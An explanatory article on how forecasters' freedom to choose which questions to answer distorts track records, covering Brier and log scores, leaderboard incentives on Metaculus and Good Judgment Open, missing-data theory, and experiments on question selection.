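# Selection effects when forecasters choose which questions to answer

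## What a track record measures, and what skipping does to it

A forecasting question is about a future event and is worded precisely enough that someone can later settle the answer. Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast such questions, gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*: whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Forecasters answer with a probability, organisers settle the question once the event happens or the deadline passes, and each forecast gets a score. A forecaster's track record is usually the average of those scores.

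Each year the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, placed the top 2% of its forecasters by average score in elite teams of "superforecasters". Its forecasters chose which questions to answer. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, report that almost 66% of the possible forecasts were missing in the first three years, which covered over 4,300 forecasters and over 300 questions. So each average reflected both how well a person forecast and which questions that person picked.

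### Scoring a single forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The average over many questions is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%, so lower is better. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using ten rain forecasts as an example. He added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and the ten forecasts' score of 0.19 would be 0.095 on the scale used here.

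The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Confident mistakes lower it sharply. A forecaster who says 99% gets −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it doesn't. Moving up to 99.9% raises the first score by 0.009 and lowers the second by 2.3.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. Metaculus gives the example of a naive rule that lacks this property, where the score is the probability placed on what happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer is about 17%, which averages 0.72 under the naive rule, while a dishonest 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% answer.

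Brier wanted this property because weather forecasters who know the scoring system may start gaming it. He hoped for a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". But properness concerns the number a forecaster gives on one occasion, and Brier's formula assumes a forecast on every occasion. A proper score therefore does not stop forecasters from gaming it by choosing when to forecast.

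### The floor under the score

Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability p of an event and reports it. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

a result that Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove on the way to showing that some forecasters do better by skipping. At p = 0.95 the expected score is 0.0475. At p = 0.6 it is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% to everything. No amount of skill gets below these figures on average, short of finding out something new about the event.

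If a forecaster reports some other number f, the same algebra gives an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the floor, which is set by the question. Only the second term, the squared error in the probability itself, depends on the forecaster. A person who says 70% when the true probability is 60% has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25, nearly all of which comes from the question.

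Evaluators can't subtract the floor from scores on real events, because a real event happens once or not at all and they can't observe p. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing AI models on simulated events. They run a computer game or a disease simulation up to a chosen moment, ask the models what will happen next, and then replay the world from that moment, typically 1,000 times, with different random seeds. They use the share of replays in which the event occurs as an estimate of p, and for events that are neither rare nor near-certain they report (f − p)² alone. On this measure, 23 of the 24 models beat a constant forecast of 50% in a city-building game. None of them did in a strategy game, though the researchers had spread the true probabilities evenly, which helps a constant 50%. So a forecaster's score depends on which questions are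 in the set, even with the floor removed.

For real questions the floor stays in the average, and a mixed set of questions can give odd results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every coin flip, and averages about 0.125. Another gives 5% on every rare event but lowers the average score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1 overall. The second looks clearly better because perfect foresight on a 5% event can lower the expected score by at most 0.0475.

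### Two equally good forecasters

Suppose two forecasters can choose which of the same 100 questions to answer. Fifty are easy, with a true probability of 0.95, and 50 are hard, with a true probability of 0.6. Both forecasters know every true probability and report it, so they are equally skilled, and as skilled as anyone can be. One answers every question. The other answers 45 of the easy questions and 5 of the hard ones.

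| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 50 × 0.0475 = 2.375 | 50 × 0.24 = 12 | 14.375 | 0.144 |
| Answers 50 | 45 × 0.0475 = 2.1375 | 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 | 3.3375 | 0.067 |

The second forecaster's average is less than half the first's, entirely because of skipping. Switching to the log score doesn't remove the gap, as the same two people would expect about −0.44 and −0.25.

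The gap is wide enough for a worse forecaster to rank first. If the second forecaster misjudged every probability by 20 percentage points, each expected score would rise by 0.2² = 0.04 and the average would be 0.107, still well ahead of the perfect forecaster who answered everything. The errors would have to reach about 28 points before the ranking flipped.

If the questions are independent, chance moves the second forecaster's average by about 0.027 in either direction, much less than the gap of 0.077. Four times as many questions in the same proportions would halve the effect of chance without changing the gap.

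Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues note in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* that average scores are comparable when everyone answers the same questions, and those questions are equally hard for everyone and equally good at telling strong forecasters from weak ones. They give the example that it is difficult to compare someone who forecasts rain in Seattle with someone who forecasts rain in Phoenix. Forecasts for next week also naturally look worse than forecasts for tomorrow, so forecasters can skip the hard part of a question by waiting to forecast. That is one reason to track coverage, the share of the available questions, or of a question's open time, for which a forecaster has a forecast standing. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters write, raw Brier scores were no use for ranking people because users could lower theirs by choosing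 easier questions.

### How large the distortion is

There is an exact formula for the damage. Give each question a 1 if the forecaster answered it and a 0 if not. Then

mean score on answered questions − mean score on all questions = Cov(answered, score) ÷ share answered.

The covariance on the right is the average of "answered × score" minus the product of the averages of "answered" and "score". It is negative when the forecaster tends to answer the questions on which they score low, and a low Brier score is a good one. The mean over answered questions is the average of "answered × score" over all the questions, divided by the share answered. Subtracting the overall mean and putting everything over the same denominator gives the formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that this is pure algebra, with no assumption about how the answers came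 to be recorded.

For the second forecaster, the average of "answered × score" is 3.3375 ÷ 100 = 0.0334. The share answered is 0.5 and the overall mean score is 0.1438, so their product is 0.0719. The covariance is 0.0334 − 0.0719 = −0.0385. Dividing it by the share answered gives −0.077, which is the mean score on answered questions (0.067) minus the overall mean (0.144).

Meng also splits the same quantity into three factors: the correlation between being answered and the score, the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, and the square root of (share skipped ÷ share answered). In the example these come to −0.8, 0.096 and 1. A forecaster who skipped just as many questions by tossing a coin would have an expected correlation of zero and no bias on average. (The −0.8 is for expected scores. Actual scores scatter more, so the correlation falls to roughly −0.4 and the spread roughly doubles,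 but the product is the same on average.)

Even a much smaller correlation can make an estimate inaccurate. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where about 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, reported how they meant to vote. The correlation between reporting a preference and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but it made the estimate of Trump's share no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400 people. Likewise, a very long list of forecasts doesn't guarantee an accurate measure of a forecaster's skill.

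The covariance depends on what the forecaster would have scored on the questions they skipped, and nobody has those scores. An evaluator therefore has to estimate it using reasonable assumptions about them.

### Why the answers are missing

Statisticians' terms for this kind of missing data go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to go missing. The terms' meanings have drifted since then. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) finds several definitions in use and notes that one of the three standard labels isn't in Rubin's paper. The plain definitions here follow section 1.2, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, of Stef van Buuren's textbook.

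Answers are missing completely at random when every answer has the same chance of being missing, as when a server fault deletes a random tenth of a site's forecasts. The forecaster loses some data, but their average score isn't biased.

Answers are missing at random when the chance of answering is the same within groups the evaluator can observe, but differs between them. Suppose a forecaster answers most of the politics questions and few of the economics ones, and within each topic the choice is unrelated to how they would have scored. The plain average is misleading, but the evaluator can correct it by averaging within each topic and then weighting the topics properly. The same method works in the two-forecaster example if the organiser has labelled the questions easy and hard. Weighting the second forecaster's 0.0475 and 0.24 equally gives 0.144, the right answer.

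Without the topic labels, the same answers are missing not at random, because the evaluator can't see what drives the skipping. Answers are also missing not at random when a forecaster skips a question on a private hunch that their estimate is off, and averaging within topics won't fix that. Van Buuren recommends looking for more data on why the values are missing, or testing how much the result changes under different assumptions.

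Forecasters skip questions for four broad types of reasons. The first is difficulty selection, which means answering questions that are easy for everyone and skipping those that are hard for everyone, as the second forecaster did. This improves a forecaster's average score without requiring skill, and an evaluator who can measure difficulty has a decent chance of correcting for it.

Knowledge selection means answering the questions on which one knows more than other forecasters. The resulting good scores reflect real knowledge, since a specialist may be right to say 95% where the best outside estimate is 60%, but they are a poor guide to how the same person would do on other subjects. A forecaster's choices can also be evidence of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that good forecasters tend to select more questions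 than bad ones.

Withholding is different in that the forecaster has made a forecast but doesn't publish it because of what it says, like a securities analyst who expects bad news about a company and keeps quiet. This mainly distorts the average published forecast, and the covariance formula still applies with the forecast in place of the score. Withheld forecasts are almost by definition missing not at random.

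Panel dropout removes people rather than questions. Suppose five members of a ten-person panel put an event at 10% and the other five put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. If three of the members who said 10% don't return for the next round, the average rises to about 24%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

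## How scoring rules reward skipping hard questions

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only once a forecaster has decided to answer. Every scoring system also gives skipped questions some value, called the default score, even if the organiser never thought about it. A forecaster who cares only about their score should answer a question if they expect an honest answer to beat the default score, and skip it otherwise.

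Whether a forecaster gains by skipping a hard question depends on how the organiser combines the scores. A forecaster who knows that an event has an 80% probability, and says so, has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the organiser adds up Brier scores and the lowest total wins, a skipped question adds 0, which is a perfect score. The forecaster should then skip every question whose outcome isn't certain, and someone who never forecasts will finish first or tie for first. If the organiser instead credits each forecaster with 0.25 minus their Brier score on each question and adds up the credits, skipping is as good as saying 50%. The forecaster should then answer, because the expected credit is 0.09 and skipping earns 0. If the organiser averages Brier scores, a skipped question leaves the average unchanged, so the question is worth answering for someone who averages 0.20 but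 not for someone who averages 0.10.

David Manheim noted that if forecasters may answer "unknown", a proper scoring rule can encourage or discourage guessing, "depending on how that option is treated". He was replying to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, the 2020 post behind Sempere and Lawsen's paper.

### Average scores

If a forecaster has answered n questions with an average Brier score of B and scores L on the next one, the new average is (nB + L) ÷ (n + 1). The average changes by (L − B) ÷ (n + 1), so it improves only if L is below B.

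Sempere and Lawsen use this to identify two ranges of questions to avoid. An honest forecaster with an average score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, because p(1 − p) is above 0.16 throughout that range. A forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen the average, since even the better outcome gives a score above 0.4² = 0.16. Better forecasters have more questions to avoid, because both ranges widen as the average improves. At an average of 0.09, they run from 10% to 90% and from 30% to 70%.

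Luck also widens the range of questions a forecaster does better to skip. Someone whose first forecast is 95%, on an event that happens, has an average Brier score of 0.0025, where lower is better. Any later forecast between 5% and 95% is certain to raise that average, and the best strategy is probably to stop.

The threshold also falls as the forecaster skips questions. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities for a large set of questions, and these are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Answering every question gives an expected average score of 0.167. Questions with probabilities between 21% and 79% raise that average, and skipping them lowers it to 0.091. Some of the remaining questions would then raise the new average, so the forecaster has a reason to skip those too, and the process repeats.

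| Round | True probabilities of the questions answered | Share of questions answered | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All | 100% | 0.167 |
| 1 | Below 21% or above 79% | 42% | 0.091 |
| 2 | Below 10% or above 90% | 20% | 0.047 |
| 3 | Below 5% or above 95% | 10% | 0.024 |

Each further round roughly halves the values in the last two columns. The process can continue until the remaining questions are all equally easy, because until then some are harder than average and dropping them helps. A forecaster who plans a season in advance can skip these rounds and answer only the most predictable question on the list.

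Requiring a minimum number of answers limits how much forecasters can improve their average score by skipping hard questions, but a fixed minimum becomes less effective as a platform adds questions. If the rules require 30 answers and the site has 100 such questions, a forecaster does best by answering the 30 with true probabilities below 15% or above 85%, for an expected average of about 0.068. If the site has 1,000 questions, the same strategy of answering only the 30 easiest gives an expected average of about 0.007.

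Good Judgment Open is the public site of the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. According to Sempere and Lawsen, its users can earn the title of superforecaster by making more than 100 predictions and finishing in the top 2%.

*Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023) describes how Metaculus redesigned its leaderboards. Metaculus first ranked users by their average Peer score, which measures how far a forecaster's log score beats the other forecasters' on the same question. The winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When the designers set a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40, and when they changed the minimum, the number of questions the winners had answered changed with it. They therefore dropped the hard cut-off. Under the current rule, described in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, anyone with less than 30 questions'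 worth of forecasts still has their total divided by 30.

Ranking by average score also discouraged people from joining questions late. Metaculus gives the example of a user with an average Peer score of +20 over 40 questions who joins another question halfway through and forecasts equally well. The user gets only +10 on that question, because the score was 0 before they joined. Their average falls to about 19.8, so they would have ranked higher by skipping it. Since 2024, Metaculus has weighted each question by how long the user had a forecast on it, which keeps the average in this example at +20.

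### Averaging the margin over the crowd

Some sites score forecasters by their margin over the crowd. If a forecaster knows the true probability p and the crowd forecasts c, the forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) and the crowd's is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The shared floor, p(1 − p), cancels, so the expected margin is the crowd's squared error, (c − p)².

But averaging the margins brings back the reward for skipping. A forecaster who beats the crowd by 0.04 on average can raise that average only by answering questions where the crowd is off by more than 20 percentage points, since 0.2² = 0.04. Suppose the crowd gives 5% to an event that the forecaster knows won't happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, so answering lowers the forecaster's average. Sempere and Lawsen use this example and compare its margin with the margins of 0.05 or more that they had seen among good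 forecasters.

*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2023), by a Good Judgment Open user, gives an example in which the crowd forecasts 2% and the true probability is 8%. A forecaster who answers 8% beats the crowd's score by 0.0036 on average but scores worse than the crowd 92% of the time. The user also found that political questions on the site attract weaker forecasters than technical ones, so the median is easier to beat on political questions. A forecaster's margin over the median "can depend as much on 'picking the right questions'" as on forecasting well.

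Sempere and Lawsen don't think this incentive is entirely bad, since it may direct people to the questions where the crowd most needs correcting. It disappears if the site adds up the margins instead of averaging them, because a margin of 0.0025 then raises a forecaster's score slightly instead of lowering it. CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a Georgetown University research centre, used a sum, and so does the basketball prediction game described in Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ*.

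### Adding up points against a fixed baseline

Metaculus's other main leaderboard adds up Baseline scores, which compare each forecast with 50%. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast always scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, so if 80% is the correct probability, the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28.

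A calibrated forecaster, meaning one whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and likewise for other probabilities, never has a negative expected score. Because the rule is proper, an honest forecast has an expected score at least as high as that of a 50% forecast, which scores 0. Skipping also scores 0, so answering never lowers a calibrated forecaster's expected score, and it raises it whenever the true probability isn't 50%. Badly calibrated forecasters can expect to lose points by answering. Someone who says 90% when the true probability is 60% loses about 42 points on average.

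The size of the reward depends heavily on the question:

| True probability | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Baseline score | 0 | 3 | 28 | 53 | 71 | 92 |

One question forecast at 99% adds about as much to a forecaster's score as 32 questions forecast at 60%. Forecasters with unlimited time score best by answering them all, but those with only an hour to spare score best by spending it on the near-certain questions, so they still have reason to skip the hard ones.

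Total scores also let forecasters make up for lower accuracy by answering more questions. If every question has a true probability of 95%, a perfect forecaster who answers 40 expects about 2,850 points. A forecaster who says 85% every time expects 64 points a question and has a higher expected total after answering 45. Metaculus presents the link with volume as a feature, since users who share a larger number of accurate predictions get higher scores. Rewarding volume is a sensible way to get forecasts, but it makes the total a poor measure of who forecasts best.

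### Copying the crowd

Until November 2023, Metaculus used points that had a constant part, which didn't depend on other people's forecasts, and a relative part, which compared the forecaster with everyone else. It multiplied the relative part by log(1 + n/20), where n was the number of forecasters, so that part counted about three and a half times as much with 200 forecasters as with 20.

The points followed a proper scoring rule, but on many questions a user could gain points whatever the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported on the resulting argument in 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that the points were a poor guide to whether to forecast and how much effort to put in. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would finish ahead of someone who spent an hour on one.

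Suppose two people forecast 20% and 40%, and a third copies their average, 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the two have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, and the copier gets 0.09. If it does happen, they have 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.50, and the copier gets 0.49. The copier beats their average score by 0.01 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the others' average forecast always beats their average score, unless the others all agree, in which case the copier ties. The log score has the same property. So when these margins are added up across questions, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average rather than leave the question blank.

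Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied to the critics in *A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule* (2021). In Astral Codex Ten's summary, he argues that more predictions make the site more useful, and that the best way to farm points is to repeat the existing forecast, which doesn't change it. Sempere and Lawsen answer that copiers rarely come back to update. If 90 people have copied 30% and then ten well-informed people forecast 80%, a plain average rises only to 35%. Metaculus reduces this problem by weighting recent forecasts more heavily, and it also hides the crowd's forecast for the first few days of many tournament questions.

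### Closing a question early

Sempere and Lawsen's most serious criticism of Good Judgment Open is about whether its scoring rewards honest forecasts. In 2021 the site averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question was open, then multiplied the result by the share of those days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. A day without a forecast therefore added nothing to the score, as if the forecaster had been perfect that day or, in the version that subtracts the crowd's score, had matched the crowd. If a question closed early, the calculation left out the days that would have followed.

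Their example is a one-year question about an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance afterwards. If it happens, those two weeks are the whole question. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52, and a mistake in them hardly counts. A forecaster who says x for two weeks and then 0 has an expected score of

0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

which is lowest at x = 74%. So a forecaster who believes 10% does best by saying 74%. Metaculus avoids this by giving every day after an early close a score of 0 and keeping it in the average. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during the original government-funded tournament, where the other participants voted not to fix it, and the private platform its superforecasters use has a proper rule.

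### Whether forecasters act on these incentives

Forecasters can improve their average score by skipping hard questions, but there is little evidence on whether they skip them for that reason.

The clearest admission is of dishonest forecasting rather than skipping. Sempere and Lawsen quote a CSET-Foretell user in the top 1%, who wrote under a question about antitrust lawsuits that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no might take five years to arrive, by which time the points wouldn't matter. One of the two, then in Metaculus's top 50, thought a user who mindlessly copied the crowd's median could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of Metaculus's top ten had done worse per question than the crowd. That person had gained from volume, but may just have enjoyed forecasting a lot. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* mentions one superforecaster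 who described doing something similar to choosing questions for the sake of the score.

Broader data also can't settle whether forecasters skip hard questions to protect their scores. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, an analysis of Metaculus questions, found that questions with more forecasters had better Brier scores, even when the comparison used the same number of forecasts from each question. This would happen if people preferred easy questions, but popular questions may also get more news coverage. In the Good Judgment Project's data, the better forecasters answered more questions, the opposite of what we would expect if they were protecting their averages. The Metaculus winners who had barely passed the minimum number of questions aren't proof of strategy either, because luck alone would produce such winners. An average over 30 questions typically differs from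 a person's true level by about three times as much as an average over 300, so the most extreme averages will usually belong to people who answered few questions.

A leaderboard can favour people who skip hard questions even if nobody skips them on purpose. Forecasters who happen to pick easy questions rise to the top, and newcomers who treat their score as feedback may gradually learn to pick them too. Sempere and Lawsen think something like this explains why early forecasts were too high on a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The early-closing flaw rewards this kind of error, but they doubt that anyone was exploiting it deliberately.

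Better tests seem possible with data the platforms already have. If forecasters aim for a minimum number of questions, the number they answer should bunch just above it among all users, including those far from the top. If they protect their averages, they should avoid uncertain questions after a lucky streak, and more so on sites that display an average than on sites that display a total. Metaculus's 2024 rule change also allows a before-and-after comparison, since users who had been protecting their averages should have started to join open questions more often.

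### When the platform chooses the questions

A forecasting firm that advertises its accuracy can choose which questions to ask, while its forecasters can't. With the 95% and 60% questions, a firm with perfect forecasts would average a Brier score of 0.086 if four-fifths of its questions were easy and 0.202 if four-fifths were hard. Both records would be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration chart wouldn't show the difference.

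A forecaster can get a better Brier score from the same knowledge by choosing questions that cover shorter periods. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any given week. "Will it fall this year?" has a true probability of about 41%, and a forecaster who gives that probability has an expected score of 0.24 (lower is better). "Will it fall this week?", asked every week, has an expected score of about 0.01 each time. The weekly version would give the forecaster a score about 24 times better, over many more questions.

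Scores also depend on when forecasts are scored. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* traced a gap in the site's track record to a menu setting. The crowd's Brier score was about 0.092 when measured as each question resolved, and 0.126 when measured over the whole time the questions were open. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the first will overestimate how much the crowd knew in advance.

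A firm that publishes its margin over another forecaster removes the floor, but it can still look for questions on which that forecaster is weak. It can also enter several contests and advertise the ones it won, as Sempere and Lawsen point out about individual forecasters.

Forecasting firms may not often choose easy questions on purpose. Obvious questions bore forecasters and are worth little to paying clients, and when clients write their own questions, the firm doesn't choose them. But the bias can arise without bad intent, because question writers naturally prefer short deadlines and clear-cut events, which are often easier to predict. Tests of AI forecasters have the same weakness, and Paleka and colleagues list skewed question sets among the reasons a good benchmark result may not carry over to the real world.

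An outsider could check a firm's record fairly easily. One way is to apply a simple rule, such as always forecasting the historical frequency of similar events, to every question the firm has published. If the rule scores nearly as well as the firm, the questions were easy. A stricter check would score the firm on a random sample of questions that someone else wrote about the same subjects and periods. The gap between that score and the advertised one, beyond what chance would produce, would estimate how much the firm's choice of questions had improved its advertised score. The firm would also have to publish every question it had asked, including those it later withdrew.

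## When forecasters choose the questions they know best

Someone who follows Brazilian politics closely but ignores the cocoa market will probably answer questions about Brazilian politics and skip those about cocoa. This is called knowledge selection, and it improves a forecaster's average score, as skipping hard questions does. But it also leads people to forecast on the questions where their forecasts are most useful, so an evaluator may do better to treat the choice as information about the forecaster than to correct for it as a distortion.

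Suppose a site has 50 politics questions, 50 economics questions, and 20 forecasters, 10 specializing in each subject. Specialists know the true probabilities in their own subject. In the other subject, their forecasts are all off by 20 percentage points in the same direction, perhaps because they read the same misleading headlines. The politics questions are hard, each with a true probability of 60%, and the economics questions are easy, each at 95%. The site publishes the plain average of the forecasts on each question.

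| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Everyone answers everything | Specialists answer only their own subject |
|---|---|---|
| Site's published forecast | 0.154 | 0.144 |
| Politics specialists | 0.164 | 0.240 |
| Economics specialists | 0.164 | 0.048 |

When forecasters choose their own questions, the published forecast falls to the floor, and one group looks five times better than the other even though the two are equally skilled. Whether real forecasters behave like this depends on whether they can tell what they know, and the evidence on that is mixed.

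### What the number of answers reveals

In a 2017 study of the Good Judgment Project, Merkle and colleagues asked whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently, and whether an evaluator could use the difference. They extended an item response model, which estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together, to include each person's choice of questions. They also examined the assumption that a single underlying trait can explain the data. They found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions and that the model could use this tendency, and concluded that the choices can add information beyond the forecasts themselves.

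Bennett (2020), in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, a doctoral thesis on how people's awareness of their own knowledge affects the accuracy of groups, sets out the general logic of such models. For each level of knowledge a person might have,

probability of that knowledge, given the data ∝ prior probability × probability of those choices × probability of those answers,

where both of the last two probabilities assume the person has that level of knowledge. An ordinary analysis leaves out the probability of the choices, which is harmless only if people with different knowledge would choose in the same way.

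To illustrate the effect of the extra term, suppose that 70% of good forecasters answer more than half the questions on a site, but only 40% of weak ones do. An evaluator who starts with even odds that a newcomer is good should raise the probability to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4) = 64% if the newcomer answers more than half, and lower it to 33% otherwise. The evaluator can make this update before any questions have resolved, which is when it is most useful, because after a hundred have resolved the scores will usually outweigh it.

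Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters and sorted them into five groups, ranked roughly by how closely they track skill. From most to least closely, the groups were past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour on the site (including how many questions people answer and which ones), psychological tests, and subject expertise. The low rank of expertise seems to count against the idea that people forecast best on what they know, although a CV or a multiple-choice test is a crude measure of what someone knows about a particular question.

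Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that these relationships are correlations. They can help an organiser find good forecasters, but they don't show that answering more questions makes anyone better. They may also break down if they are used in a score. Merkle and colleagues say a side benefit of their model is that it could give forecasters a new incentive to take part. But a weak forecaster who learns that volume counts can answer everything by copying the crowd. If 70% of weak forecasters did so, the newcomer in the example would be back to even odds.

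Bo and colleagues, by contrast, assume that forecasters pick questions that look easy or are in subjects where they believe they have expertise, and that this typically leads evaluators to overestimate them. The two views are compatible, because how many questions someone answers and which ones they answer affect the record differently. In the example from the first section, a forecaster who answered 90 of the 100 questions, skipping ten hard ones, would lower their expected average only from 0.144 to 0.133, while the one who answered 50 lowered it to 0.067. People who answer nearly everything can't improve their average much by choosing questions, so if good forecasters answer more, a ranking by average score is biased against them.

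### Crowds that chose their trivia questions

The most direct evidence that people can choose well comes from general-knowledge questions. Bennett's thesis reprints two experiments first published in 2018 with Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers. In the first, 166 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw 100 questions with two possible answers. Half got an easy set and half a hard set. Everyone rated the difficulty of all 100 questions, in blocks of 20. In each half, 39 people chose five questions to answer from each block, while a computer picked five at random for the other 44.

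The second experiment repeated the easy version with 118 new people and added a group who could answer as many questions as they felt they could answer well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people given random questions and then for people who chose theirs.

| Questions | Individuals' average | Average across questions | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, choose 5 of 20 | 67 → 86 | 67 → 79 | 73 → 82.5 |
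| Hard, choose 5 of 20 | 49 → 54 | 49 → 57 | 46 → 58.5 |
| Easy again, choose 5 of 20 | 69 → 84 | 69 → 74 | 78.5 → 76 |
| Easy again, choose any number | 69 → 83 | 69 → 76 | 78.5 → 82 |

In the first row, the choosers scored 19 points higher, although people were assigned to the two groups at random and so should have known about the same amount on average. Bennett warns that an analyst who overlooked that the choosers picked their own questions would wrongly conclude that they were more knowledgeable, and that this error "could be catastrophic" in comparisons between individuals.

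The first two columns of results also allow a rough split between the two kinds of selection. The individuals' average counts a popular question many times, while the average across questions counts each one once. In the first experiment's easy set, the gain from choosing falls from 19 points to 12 when every question counts equally. So about 7 points came from people crowding onto questions that choosers tended to get right, and about 12 came from choosers knowing more about a given question than people who had drawn it at random. In the second experiment, the knowledge part was about 5 points out of 15 for those who chose five from each block, and 7 out of 14 for those who could answer any number. (The split is only approximate, partly because seven questions attracted no volunteers in each of the easy sets where people chose five per block.)

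Questions that people rated easier on average were much more popular, with a correlation of −0.90 between popularity and rated difficulty. People also favoured questions they found easier than other people did, choosing these about 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

The evidence that choosing questions improves the crowd is weaker for the majority vote, which is the answer a user of the crowd would normally act on. Bennett reports Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. For the average across questions in the first easy set, the factor was over 4,800. For the majority vote it was only 1.9, and 4.0 on the hard set. In the second experiment, the majority-vote data fit no difference about seven times better than a real one, whichever kind of choice people had. Bennett argues that the majority vote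 is a blunt measure, since a crowd is usually just right or wrong on each question, and that finer measures should count for more. That is reasonable, but the practical gain from choosing is still uncertain.

People who could answer any number of questions answered 44 on average, while everyone else had to answer 25. They were about as accurate as those who chose five per block, so they seem to have had a decent idea of the limits of their knowledge.

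Bennett also tested that ability directly, by mixing six questions with no correct answer into 94 ordinary ones and letting people decline to answer. The number of impossible questions a person declined predicted how much they would help the crowd better than their accuracy did. Crowds made up only of people who declined all six were smaller but more accurate. For trivia, then, an evaluator can measure how well people know when not to answer.

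### Whether forecasters can choose as well

Choosing forecasting questions well is harder than choosing general-knowledge questions, because nobody knows the answers yet. Forecasters have to judge which questions they would predict well after some research. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, tested whether forecasters are less accurate when they have less choice. They recruited novices through Mechanical Turk and used 25 questions on subjects such as share prices and the war in Syria, all due to resolve within six weeks.

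In their first experiment, 307 people ranked the questions by how much they wanted to forecast them. Everyone then received their own top three, but the researchers told some of them that a computer had picked the questions at random. The two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.05 standard deviations. Since everyone got the questions they preferred, this only tests whether people forecast worse when they *believe* they had no choice.

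In the second experiment, another 270 people each chose three questions to forecast from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25, so those with a menu of three had no choice. People with larger menus said they had known more about their topics beforehand, and there was some sign that they enjoyed the task more. But menu size made no detectable difference to accuracy and explained under 1% of the variation in it.

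Having more questions to choose from should have improved scores even for people with no special knowledge, if they had looked for the most predictable ones. They had a reason to look, because the top 10% of forecasters shared a $500 bonus. Either they weren't trying to find the easy questions or they couldn't recognise them. This is mild evidence, at least for novices, against the worry that everyone raises their average score by choosing easy questions.

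These results and Bennett's can both be right. Widmer and colleagues suggest that novices lack an accurate sense of their own forecasting ability, and cite an unpublished study of theirs in which similar participants couldn't tell their accurate forecast revisions from their inaccurate ones. Bennett's results on hard questions are consistent with this, since people who know almost nothing about any of the questions have little basis for choosing among them. People given random questions from that set did no better than a coin toss, and choosing raised individuals' accuracy by only 5 points, too little to rule out chance.

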